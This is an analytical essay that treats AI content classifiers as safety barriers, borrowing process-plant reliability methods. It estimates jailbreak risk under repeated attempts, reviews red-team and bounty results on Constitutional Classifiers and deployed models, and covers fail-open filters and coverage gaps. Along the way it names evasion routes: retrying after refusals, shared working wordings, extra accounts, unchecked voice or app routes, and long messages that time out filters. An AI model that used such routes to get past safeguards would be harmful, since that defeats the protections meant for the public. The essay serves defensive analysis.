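An analyst who treats the 5% miss rate as a probability of failure on demand (PFD) can credit the input classifier with a risk reduction factor of 20. (A second classifier with the same miss rate would not necessarily add another factor of 20.) The credit is justified only if the prohibited messages that users send are like random draws from the population that the test messages represent. Demands on plant equipment come fairly close to this, since a driver who delivers too much gasoline is not looking for a delivery that the trip will miss. But someone who wants weapon instructions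 may be looking for a message that the classifier will miss, and can try again after every refusal.

### Twenty tries

Suppose first that each try has an independent 5% chance of getting through. A user who makes *n* tries gets nothing only if the classifier catches all of them, so:

chance that at least one try gets through = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

For 20 tries this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The credit therefore depends on what counts as a demand. The bow-tie for the chat service names a user as the threat, not a message. If the day's 100 prohibited messages come from 100 people who try once each, five of them get the instructions, and the factor of 20 is right. If they come from five people who try 20 times each, about three of the five get the instructions, and the factor is about 1.6. The classifier raises about 95 flags in both cases. For a user with 20 tries to have only a 5% chance of getting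 the instructions, the classifier would need a miss rate of about 0.26% per message.

The company can allow fewer than 20 tries. If it bans a user at the third flag, the chance that the user gets a message through before the ban is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, however patient the user is. The risk reduction factor is then about 7, with no change to the classifier.

A ban works only if the user can't easily come back. Someone who opens four accounts gets 12 tries and a 46% chance of succeeding. Bans can also remove innocent users. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a heavy user who sends 3,000 harmless messages can expect three false flags, and is more likely than not to lose the account if flags never expire. The company could let flags expire after a week, but this gives a patient attacker more tries.

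### Why the tries are not independent

Sending the same message 20 times doesn't improve its chance of getting past the classifier if the classifier gives it the same score each time. Suppose 5% of users know a wording that always works and the other 95% know none. The miss rate is 5%, but a randomly chosen user's chance of success after 20 tries is also 5%, not the 64% that independent tries would give. If somebody posts the wording on a forum, the chance for everyone who reads the post is close to 100%.

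| User | Chance of getting through | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| Tries once | 5% | 20 |
| Keeps trying, banned at the third flag | 14% | 7 |
| Makes 20 independent tries, no ban | 64% | 1.6 |
| Has a wording that works | Close to 100% | About 1 |

An attacker's skill matters as well as persistence. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared random attacks with expert ones on the same deployed models. They call a jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards) universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

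Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 attacks that software had assembled at random from a pool of known techniques. Of these, 63 were universal jailbreaks against xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Experts then assembled 500 attacks from the same pool, and 385 were universal against Grok and 231 against Gemini. The share of universal jailbreaks against Grok thus rose from 6% to 77% with the same safeguards. The experts had not tuned their attacks to either model, and the study left out methods that adjust an attack to the model's responses. Adaptive attackers have defeated many published defences, and in February 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

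### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has tested its own classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that describe permitted and restricted content. For example, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model wrote permitted and restricted questions and answers, and the team translated and paraphrased them to add variety.

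The team trained two classifiers on these examples. One scores the user's input. The other scores the model's answer as the model writes it, and cuts the answer off when the score passes a threshold.

Sharma and colleagues concentrated on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs a reliable answer at each. Their simple model gives an attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, based on their most successful tester. The chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps of a ten-step process is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Needing many answers therefore lowers the attacker's chance of success, although repeated tries raise it. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, but a universal jailbreak violates that assumption because wording that works on one question usually works on the rest.

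Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak against a prototype classifier system. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (at least about 3,200). They submitted 113 reports, but none got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. The test did not ban users for being blocked. Sharma and colleagues counted people as active only if the classifiers had blocked them at least three times, so banning users after three blocks would have removed every active tester.

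One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that let testers see up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) after the classifier had raised its flag. In bow-tie terms, the detector worked but the actuator responded late. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a later summary, does mention one universal jailbreak from a bug bounty, which may come from a different round of testing.

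The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too many refusals for a usable product, so the team trained an improved version and tested it with automated attacks. Jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against a model with only its trained refusal, and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers added. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, and running them took 23.7% more computing. This low refusal rate was measured on the improved version, whereas the thousands of hours of human attack were directed at the prototype.

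Dividing 86 by 4.4 gives a factor of about 20, which happens to match the invented classifier's. On a sample of the human testers' own prompts, the prototype cut the success rate from about 14% to 0.5%, a factor of 28, and its input classifier alone cut it by a factor of 7. These factors compare systems on a fixed list of attacks. An analyst who used one of them as a risk reduction factor would have to believe that real weapon-builders choose their attacks in the same proportions as they appear on the list.

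### The 2026 successor

Further testing at Anthropic found ways past the 2025 design, partly because it checked questions and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that checks each answer together with its question. To save computing, all traffic first goes through a probe, a small calculation on the numbers that the chat model already produces internally as it writes. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores to make a final decision.

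Testers made about 198,000 attempts on this system in about 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, which Cunningham and colleagues define as an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. Their own copy of the 2025 design had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. The rate fell from 0.019 to 0.005 per thousand attempts, but one more discovery would have doubled the newer figure.

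Most of the 198,000 attempts were probably steps towards an attack, not separate demands on a finished barrier, so the one success among them does not imply a PFD of 0.000005. The attack that worked might also have kept working until somebody repaired the classifier.

The result is more informative about the effort an attack takes. The testers together needed about 1,700 hours to find one serious hole, although the person who found it spent only 30. Testing laboratories similarly rate safes by how many minutes a skilled person with tools needs to open them. To turn hours into risk reduction, an analyst also needs to know how many would-be attackers are willing to spend that long, which no test of the classifier can measure.

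The effort needed to find a universal jailbreak also depends on who is testing. In the bounty programme for an intermediate version, nobody found one that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The new system needs 3.5% of the computing of the earlier design, and Anthropic puts its total overhead at about 1%. The team ran it for a month on live traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a "shadow deployment", which normally means that a system's decisions do not affect users. It flagged 0.05% of requests. Anthropic reports this as an 87% drop from the earlier 0.38%, but Cunningham and colleagues also give a rate of 0.073% for their copy of the earlier design, and compared with that rate the drop is about a third.

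### Independent tests of deployed models

In December 2025, UKTN (2025) reported that the AI Security Institute, a government body with no product to defend, had found every system it tested still vulnerable. The time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase.

FAR.AI's July 2026 tests are newer and cover four models under the same conditions. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whether they chose attacks at random or with expert help. They estimated that an attacker using their random search would spend about $58 to find one for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the likely cost for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol above $14,000, if such a jailbreak exists.

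These results concern each company's safeguards as a whole. OpenAI, for instance, combines training the model to refuse, classifiers and later detection of abuse, so an analyst cannot credit GPT-5.6 Sol's result to its classifiers alone. FAR.AI is independent of the four developers, but it had dealt with at least one of them before. Cunningham and colleagues thank it for attacking versions of Anthropic's system.

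Results for GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, show how much the method of testing can matter. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for it either, but The Decoder reports that the AI Security Institute found one in six hours, and that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. The two tests may have involved different safeguards, because OpenAI updated them after the institute's finding and the institute could not verify the final configuration. Even so, finding no universal jailbreak with a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that safeguards would withstand an expert with several hours to attack them.

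Effectiveness also varies by subject within one model. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, describes a model that took about five hours to break on a narrow set of biological misuse requests and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. On a bow-tie, those subjects would be separate threat lines, so a risk reduction factor credited to the classifier on the biology line should not be applied to the others.

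### The price in false alarms

Engineers in a plant usually decide how much risk reduction they need and then buy equipment that can deliver it. Sharma and colleagues instead started with limits on false alarms, such as an increase of no more than half a percentage point on one set of ordinary conversations, and then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. This makes sense for a commercial product, but it means accepting whatever miss rate those limits allow.

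The chat service handles 10 million messages a day, so the prototype's refusal rate of 44% would mean 4.4 million refusals a day. A rate of 0.38% would mean 38,000, and 0.05% would mean 5,000. Lowering the refusal rate with the same classifier would lead to more misses.

Anthropic set a strict classifier threshold for biology questions in Claude Fable 5. It expected many false alarms and accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. A less capable model answers the requests that the classifiers block, so a false alarm is less disruptive to users than an outright refusal, which makes a strict threshold easier to accept.

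Average rates can hide which users are affected most. Tech Jacks Solutions cites an Anthropic figure that the switch to the weaker model happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that it happened 100% of the time on one benchmark, ProgramBench. A biologist or a security engineer may therefore be switched to the weaker model much more often than the average user.

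Fixing a gap in a safeguard can also increase false alarms. After Amazon reported a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block it. The security company F5 says that, by Anthropic's account, the classifier stops the technique in more than 99% of tests but also flags some legitimate coding requests. A 99% block rate would reduce risk by a factor of 100 for people who use exactly that technique, but it doesn't measure protection against other techniques. Discussing a different set of Fable 5 safeguards, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false alarms while the company refined its classifiers against new threats.

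### Benchmark scores and real demands

Developers often compare classifiers on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of labelled messages that may include similar numbers of harmful and harmless ones. If half the messages in a benchmark were harmful, 99.9% of the input classifier's flags would be genuine, compared with about one in 106 on the chat service.

The rarity of harmful messages does not change the miss rate at a given threshold, but it does affect which threshold a company can afford. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, present a classifier that compares how probable a text would be if it were unsafe with how probable it would be if it were safe. It flags the text if the first probability is larger, a rule that assumes equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts. Standard decision theory gives a more general rule, which is to flag a message when:

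P(text | unsafe) / P(text | safe) > (harmless messages per harmful message) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The right-hand side is 1 when harmful and harmless messages are equally common and a miss is as bad as a false alarm. The chat service receives about 100,000 harmless messages for each harmful one, so if the two errors are equally bad, the right-hand side is about 100,000. It returns to 1 only if the company considers a miss 100,000 times as bad as a false alarm. That may well be reasonable for weapon instructions, but a company that copies the benchmark's threshold has accepted this ratio without discussing it.

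A PFD also has to reflect the mix of harmful messages that people really send. In the following invented case, the classifier has the same miss rate for each type of request throughout, and only the mix changes:

| Type of prohibited request | Miss rate | Share of benchmark | Share of real demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1% | 80% | 30% |
| Disguised in a familiar way | 21% | 20% | 50% |
| Disguised in a new way | 80% | 0% | 20% |

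On the benchmark, the miss rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%, which gives a risk reduction factor of 20. Weighted by real demands, the miss rate is 0.3 × 1% + 0.5 × 21% + 0.2 × 80%, or about 27%, and the factor falls below 4. The mix would probably get worse over time, because people whose plain requests fail have a reason to disguise them.

The misses may also differ in how much harm they do. In *BingoGuard*, Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) had experts grade the severity of harmful responses and found that a classifier's "unsafe" score was only weakly related to severity. A company therefore cannot assume that the responses just below its threshold are the mildest. Yin and colleagues also note that datasets follow different labelling guidelines, so a response may count as safe in one and unsafe in another. The same classifier can therefore have a different miss rate under each set of labels,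 even when it lets through the same responses.

The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun to use safeguard tests to estimate the remaining risk. The right-hand column of the table is the hardest to fill in, because the company's log shows the requests the classifier caught but not those it missed. Without good estimates for that column, it seems safer to draw separate threat lines for different users. A factor near 20 may be fair for people who ask once in plain words. For a skilled attacker who can keep trying, the evidence so far hardly supports a factor much above 1, unless the company can show how long its safeguards withstand attack and how reliably it bans people in the meantime.

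## Availability: guardrails that fail open, are switched off or were never deployed

Availability is the share of demands on which the barrier is in place and running. It is separate from measures of accuracy such as the miss rate, which cover only the messages that a classifier checks. Even a very accurate classifier cannot catch a message if the software has crashed or if the message arrives by a route that nobody connected to it.

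The two numbers multiply:

share caught = availability × (1 − miss rate)

Suppose the chat service's input classifier still catches 95% of the prohibited messages it checks, but it checks only 98% of the traffic. It then catches 0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1% of all prohibited messages. Of the 100 prohibited messages a day, two go unchecked and the classifier misses 4.9 of the other 98, so the risk reduction factor falls from 20 to about 14.5. Retraining cannot stop the two unchecked messages, so even if the classifier caught every prohibited message it checked, the factor could not exceed 50.

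### When users can choose the unchecked route

The 93.1% figure assumes that prohibited messages are as common in the unchecked traffic as in the checked traffic. This is reasonable if the gap comes from servers restarting at unpredictable moments, because users can't time their requests to match, but not if the unchecked 2% consists of, say, voice messages, because anyone can choose to send one.

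| Prohibited messages sent by the unchecked route | Share caught | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 93.1% | 14.5 |
| 20% | 76% | 4.2 |
| 50% | 47.5% | 1.9 |
| 100% | 0% | 1 |

The company's statistics would show 98% coverage in every row, because 100 messages out of 10 million are too few to change the figure. Users don't need to know why the route works to use it again. Someone who gets an answer by voice after three refusals by text will probably use voice the next time. Drawing the unchecked route as a separate threat line, with no classifier on it, therefore seems better than averaging it with the rest.

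### The Azure filter

Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service for companies that build products on OpenAI's models, has a content filter that checks both the prompt and the answer. If the filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request goes through "without content filtering", according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. Engineers call this fail-open. A fail-closed filter would block the request instead.

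An unfiltered answer arrives with status code 200, the usual code for a successful web request, so a program that checks only the status code will treat it like an answer that passed the filter. A prompt that the filter blocks produces a 400 error instead. The only sign that the filter failed is an error message inside its results, and Microsoft advises developers to check for it.

The customer's code therefore partly determines how the finished product fails. If the code withholds every answer that carries the error message, the product fails closed, even though Microsoft's filter fails open. Products that use the same filter can differ in this way, so an analyst has to examine the product as well as the filter. The customer can also count the errors to measure how much traffic went unfiltered, but that count gives availability only if the failures are unrelated to the content of the messages.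 A red team could test whether very long messages make the filter time out, which would let users cause the failure themselves.

### The cost of failing open or closed

If the chat service's filter is down for 2% of traffic, failing open lets two prohibited messages a day reach the model. Failing closed stops both but also turns away about 200,000 harmless messages, or about 100,000 for each prohibited message stopped, the same ratio as in the choice of a threshold. For weapon instructions, failing closed may be an easy choice, especially since most of the users turned away can try again a few minutes later.

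A company soon finds out that a filter has failed closed because users complain. A filter that fails open can go unnoticed until somebody checks the error count, since the service appears to work normally. An attacker might exploit either design by overloading a fail-open filter to get past it or a fail-closed one to shut down the service.

Stopping is not always the safe response. Engineers design a furnace's fuel valve to close when it loses power, but they may design a cooling-water valve to open, because the plant would overheat without water. They say the cooling-water valve "fails open", which is the safe outcome there, so the phrase can mislead people who move between process engineering and AI. A chatbot that goes silent could similarly harm a user in a crisis. A fixed message with a helpline number might be safer than silence or an unfiltered answer.

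The chat service could also compromise by holding answers until the filter recovers, or by switching all users to a weaker model that cannot write the instructions.

### Gaps in coverage

A filter can run without interruption and still not cover everything. Microsoft's does not cover audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text, although a developer who passes the transcript to a chat model can have it filtered there as a prompt. Azure also has an optional check for instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document, such as an email the chatbot summarises. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, an older page, explains that this check works on text the developer has tagged as a document. If the developer forgets the tags, the check does not apply to the email.

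The older page also lists eight languages, including English, Japanese and Chinese, in which Microsoft trained and tested its filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The service can work in many others, but the quality may vary, and Microsoft tells customers to do their own testing. A filter that performs poorly on Swahili messages is still running, so this is strictly an accuracy problem. But if nobody has measured the miss rate in Swahili, the analyst has no number to put on the bow-tie, and the cautious choice is to give the filter no credit on that line.

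With Microsoft's approval, a customer can turn the content filters off or set them to "annotate only", which labels harmful content without blocking it and so leaves only a barrier element. Exemptions can be sensible, since a company that moderates hate speech may need a model that will process it. But for exempt customers the blocking barrier has an availability of zero, however well it works for everyone else.

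Companies may not know about all the gaps in their guardrails. Ofcom, the British regulator, described one in *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*. The social network X had put pornography behind an age check, but in certain circumstances people could still see it from accounts that had not passed the check. X fixed the fault after Ofcom raised it.

### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo, and Volvo had equipped it with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), neither was active because both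 switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving.

Uber and Volvo had technical reasons for this. Their radars operated on the same frequencies, so each might misinterpret the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize commands if both systems tried to brake.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on. The car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The real car hit her at 39 mph. The simulation may overstate the system's performance, because Volvo ran it and assumed that the sensors worked ideally. The pedestrian function was also meant for speeds up to 43 mph, and the real car was going slightly faster when it was 1.4 seconds from impact, the point at which the simulated brakes came on. Still, the simulation is good evidence that the missing barrier could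 have prevented the collision or made it less severe. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of redundancy without fully replacing it.

Uber's own system could brake, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second after detecting an emergency. During that second, the system checked the hazard and the human operator had a chance to take over. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The worry was understandable, since another vehicle had hit the test car from behind in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, though not necessarily because of a false alarm. In Tempe, the system detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, so the delay used up nearly all the remaining time.

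Volvo's automatic braking was available whenever a person drove the car, but never when Uber's system did. If people often drove the car, its average availability over all miles would look respectable, but that average would not be useful for assessing the test drives.

### How plants manage a bypass

Process plants also switch safeguards off. To replace a level sensor on a gasoline tank in use, a technician may first have to bypass the overfill trip, because the work could otherwise shut off the flow. A well-run plant treats this as a temporary change that needs permission. The permit typically lists the trip, the reason for the bypass, who approved it and when it ends. It also sets out a substitute measure, such as stopping deliveries to that tank or posting someone beside it with a radio and the authority to stop the pump.

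The time limit on a bypass has a large effect on the probability of failure on demand. If a trip fails on one demand in a hundred and demands arrive at random, bypassing it for eight hours a year raises that probability only from 0.01 to about 0.011. If somebody forgets to remove the bypass for a month, it rises to about 0.09.

When the work ends, somebody should also test the trip, because a signature alone would not have revealed the misconfigured switch at Buncefield.

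In Tempe, the main substitute for Volvo's braking was the human operator, who was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, so she was available as a barrier for at most about two-thirds of that time. The NTSB gave her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

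Uber had reason to doubt that its operators were an adequate substitute. In the months before the crash, it had caught 18 of them breaking its rule against using phones, although it seldom checked the videos from inside the cars. It had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The bypass had no end date because it was part of the car's design. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies and worked with Volvo on a rule for conflicting brake commands. When testing on public roads resumed nine months later, Uber's and Volvo's systems ran together. A time limit on the bypass might have prompted that work earlier.

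The same routine would suit the chat service. Suppose an update makes the input classifier flag every message that contains the word "reaction", and an engineer wants to turn it off. The permit could limit the outage to four hours, after which the software would turn the classifier back on automatically. In the meantime, the company could run the previous version or refuse all chemistry questions. Microsoft already has part of such a routine, because customers must submit an application form before they can fully modify the filters. A plant engineer would also want to know when the approval expires and what the customer does in place of the filter.

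### Grok: a block that came after the harm

In early January 2026, users of X were using its chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, analysed a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok had made over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated at least 1.8 million, counting only images of women. "Sexualised" is a broad label, so both totals probably include images that a narrow block on undressing real people would have allowed.

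It is unclear whether Grok had a poor safeguard or none. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Ofcom investigates X's Grok as scrutiny of deepfakes and nudification tools increases* (2026), Grok's image tool, unlike its competitors, appeared to have no safeguards against such images. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) refers both to "weak guardrails" and to a "lack of guardrails". Outsiders see the same images in either case, but a weak classifier needs better training or a lower threshold, while a missing one needs to be built and connected. Only xAI's records of what its software checked could settle the question.

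If the estimate of 3 million images is roughly right, a classifier with a 5% miss rate would still have let 150,000 through. That is a very poor result for a safeguard, but it is 95% fewer images than with no classifier. In this case, deploying even a mediocre classifier would have blocked far more images than any later improvement to it.

X first restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January, The Independent reports. This reduced the number of people who could make such requests but did not stop subscribers. X introduced tighter technical restrictions on 14 January. In a statement that appears in Radio Royal's *Ofcom welcomes Grok sexualised image restrictions and says investigation ongoing*, X said that the Grok account would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing for anyone, including subscribers. X blocked the generation of new images of real people in bikinis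 or underwear only in places where such images are illegal.

The new restrictions also did not cover the separate Grok app. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the app was still undressing real people after X had restricted the feature. Users blocked on X could therefore switch to the app. Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into X on 12 January but said in February that it lacked the power to investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone service. The investigation into X was still open on 14 October, when Ofcom narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert.

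The incident also shows why availability should be measured by demands instead of days. If a block had been missing for only those eleven days and had worked without a fault for the rest of the year, its availability by the calendar would be 97%, even though it had missed the entire surge.

### Evaluations with the classifiers off

Testers sometimes switch safeguards off on purpose, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with classifiers in a July 2026 evaluation. Such tests can't show whether the switched-off classifiers work, although headlines can make the results sound like guardrail failures.

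Suppose testers send 200 prohibited requests to a model with its classifiers off, and it answers 50 of them. Those 50 answers are the demand on the output classifier. The other 150 reflect the model's trained refusal, unless the testers have removed that too. To find out how many of the 50 answers the output classifier would catch, the testers have to switch it on and repeat the requests. If three answers then get through, its miss rate on this test is about 3 in 50, or 6%. Anthropic made both measurements in its automated tests of Constitutional Classifiers.

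Testing a model with its classifiers off is still useful, because a classifier that blocks nearly everything would hide how dangerous the model is without it. The results also indicate what to expect when a filter fails open or a customer has an exemption. A developer can correctly object that the test did not measure the public version, which has classifiers, but those classifiers reduce the risk only while they are running.

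If the chat service's model answers a quarter of its 100 daily prohibited requests and its output classifier misses 5% of the answers it checks, about 1.25 answers a day reach users when the classifier is always available. At 98% availability, about 1.7 a day reach users, including 0.5 from the 2% of answers that the classifier doesn't check.

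## Auditability: performance standards and tests for classifiers that drift

The chat service's 5% miss rate and 98% availability are invented. On a real bow-tie, the third CCPS criterion, "auditable", means that somebody must be able to check such figures while the service is running. Offshore oil regulators make such checks possible by expecting companies to write a performance standard for each important safeguard.

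### Performance standards offshore

A performance standard should start with a precise aim, according to *Control measures and performance standards* (2025), guidance from NOPSEMA, Australia's offshore safety regulator. For a gas detection system, the company has to decide whether the aim is to detect any gas or only gas concentrated enough to burn.

The British offshore industry sorts the rest under five headings, which Richardson and Bowker, in *Assurance and Verification Practitioner's Guide*, define in a sentence each. NOPSEMA uses nearly the same ones:

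- Functionality is what the safeguard has to do. For a firewater system, this includes the amount of water, the delivery rate per square metre and the time from the start of the fire to the first water.
- Availability is the share of time that the safeguard is able to work. A firewater pump that is ready for 8,585 hours a year has an availability of 98%.
- Reliability is how likely the safeguard is to work on demand. If mechanics get faster at repairing the same recurring fault, the pump's availability improves but its reliability does not.
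- Survivability is whether the safeguard still works once the accident has begun. A refuge on a platform may have to hold out for an hour.
- Interaction, which NOPSEMA calls dependency, covers the other systems that the safeguard relies on.

The requirements should be measurable. In one of NOPSEMA's examples, a production vessel must reduce the pressure in its process equipment to 6.5 bar above atmospheric within 12 minutes. The control system logs pressure against time, so an auditor can compare the log with the requirement.

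A clear standard also defines what counts as a failure. NOPSEMA's *Damage, loss or removal of a technical or other control measure* (2025) describes a platform with two firewater pumps, each able to supply all the water needed. If one fails to start in its weekly test, the system still counts as impaired because the standard requires both pumps to be available at all times.

Richardson and Bowker, of the engineering firm Atkins, separate design standards from operational ones. For a pump, the design standard sets the flow it must deliver, and the operational standard sets how the crew will keep checking that flow. They found companies that had used the design standards unchanged in operation, in at least one case for several years. An AI developer makes much the same mistake if it tests a classifier before launch and then quotes the result for as long as the product is on sale.

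### A standard for the output classifier

The standard below covers the chat service's output classifier together with the code that blocks answers. Its limits are invented.

| Heading | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | No user receives weapon instructions, as version 3 of the content policy defines them | Yearly review of the policy |
| Functionality | Score every complete answer and withhold any that scores above 0.8, within two seconds | Log of scores, thresholds and times |
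| Availability | Check at least 99.9% of answers, and withhold the rest | Daily count of answers without a valid score |
| Reliability | Miss at most 5% of prohibited answers, including failures of the blocking code, and flag at most 0.1% of harmless ones | Tests with known prohibited answers, and review of flagged answers |
| Survivability | Meet the same limits at three times normal traffic and during a jailbreak attempt | Load test and red-team exercise |
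| Interaction | Use only with the listed versions of the chat model, the classifier and the policy | Retest when any of them changes |

Survivability applies to classifiers as well as to physical equipment. A prohibited answer reaches the output classifier only if the model's refusal has already failed, often because the user has disguised the request. Testing the classifier only on answers to plain questions would therefore miss the conditions in which it has to work.

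Sklet would add a description of the event that triggers the barrier, which is a pressure for a relief valve and a definition in words for the classifier. Norway's regulator, now called Havtil, expects performance requirements to be verifiable. The 5% limit is verifiable only if the policy also settles borderline cases, probably with examples.

### Testing a valve

An emergency shutdown valve can stand open for months, and if it sticks, nobody notices because the plant runs as before. *Towards a holistic approach for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (Øien, Hauge and colleagues, 2015) explains that such failures are found only when the equipment is tested or actually needed. Technicians therefore proof-test the valve at regular intervals by signalling it to close and checking that it does.

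The length of the interval determines how long a stuck valve can go unnoticed. If the valve sticks at a constant rate λ, the chance that it has stuck by time *t* after a test is about λ*t*. This chance grows from zero just after one test to λτ just before the next, where τ is the interval between tests. A demand can come at any moment, so the average probability of failure on demand is halfway between the two:

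average PFD ≈ λτ / 2

The approximation holds if λτ is small, the test reveals every failure and the technicians repair the valve at once.

In Øien and colleagues' example, a valve's manufacturer reports a rate of one hidden failure per million hours. With a test every 12 months, or 8,760 hours, the average PFD is 0.0044, below the required 0.01. A platform with 30 of these valves should see about one failure in four years, but the operator finds six in three years. Combining this experience with the manufacturer's figure gives a rate of four per million hours, which raises the PFD to about 0.018. Testing every six months lowers it to 0.0088.

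Even valve records can be misleading. Researchers who read all the failure reports for one set of shutdown valves found that the automatic test reports contained only about half of the failures. Crews had discovered the others in normal use.

### Why half the interval does not work for a classifier

A classifier has no parts that can rust or stick, and the same model file normally gives the same message the same score a year later. But Ringstad and colleagues warn that AI may not keep its qualified performance as traditional automation does, and they call for qualification throughout the system's life. They are partly concerned with systems that keep learning in service. The chat service's classifier doesn't learn after its release, but its miss rate changes as the conditions around it change.

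The valve formula also assumes that a safeguard is as good as new after each test. A valve that has just closed properly has a PFD near zero, whereas a classifier that has just passed its test still misses 5% of prohibited messages. If changes around it added one percentage point a month, and the company retrained it back to 5% at every test, the average would be:

average miss rate = 5% + (1% per month × months between tests) / 2

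The average is 11% with yearly tests and 8% with tests every six months. Halving the interval halves only the part due to drift, so more frequent testing can never bring the average below 5%.

Even this version is too simple, because λ for a valve comes from experience with many similar valves, and nobody has a comparable figure for the monthly drift of a classifier. Drift can also come in jumps, since a new wording that gets past the classifier may spread in an afternoon, and a company can replace its chat model overnight.

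### Changes in messages and in the meaning of harm

New messages can differ from the training examples even when the definition of harm stays the same. Users adopt new slang, write in other languages or find new ways to disguise old requests. *Zero-Training Temporal Drift Detection for Transformer Sentiment Models* (2025) reports accuracy drops of up to 23.4% on social media posts about COVID-19 and 15.6% on posts about an election. These results show that a text classifier's accuracy can fall sharply during major events, but the models judged whether posts were positive or negative, so a weapons filter may perform differently.

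The definition of harm can also change while the classifier and the messages stay the same. Suppose the company prohibits advice on buying certain chemicals. If 20 messages a day ask for such advice and the input classifier catches none of them, it now misses 25 of 120 prohibited messages a day instead of 5 of 100, and its miss rate rises from 5% to 21%.

Hate speech involves both kinds of change, since new insults appear and old words become insulting. *HALTT* (2026), a project to build a dictionary of more than a century of hateful terms, cites earlier studies in which hate speech classifiers performed much worse on text from periods far from their training data. *Hatevolution* (2025) tested language models, including OpenAI's moderation software, on posts from 2017 to 2022. Over those years, most got worse at detecting hateful posts and better at recognising harmless ones. The study used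 F1 scores, which combine misses with false alarms, so a change in how common hateful posts were could explain part of the pattern.

Weapon instructions probably drift more slowly than insults, because the underlying chemistry doesn't change with fashion. But the ways users disguise their requests may change as fast as insults do. The output classifier depends less on how a request is worded, so it should drift more slowly than the input classifier, at least until users start asking for encoded answers.

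### Changes in the guarded model

An output classifier checks what the chat model writes, so a new version of the model can affect the barrier, most simply by refusing more or less often. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) presents AI Watchman, a system that tests chatbots over time with material from more than 3,000 Wikipedia pages. The paper found that refusals varied between models and over time, under policies that companies often did not disclose. If the chat service's model used to answer 25 of the 100 daily prohibited requests and an update raises this to 50, the output classifier lets through 2.5 answers a day instead of 1.25, even though its miss rate is still 5%.

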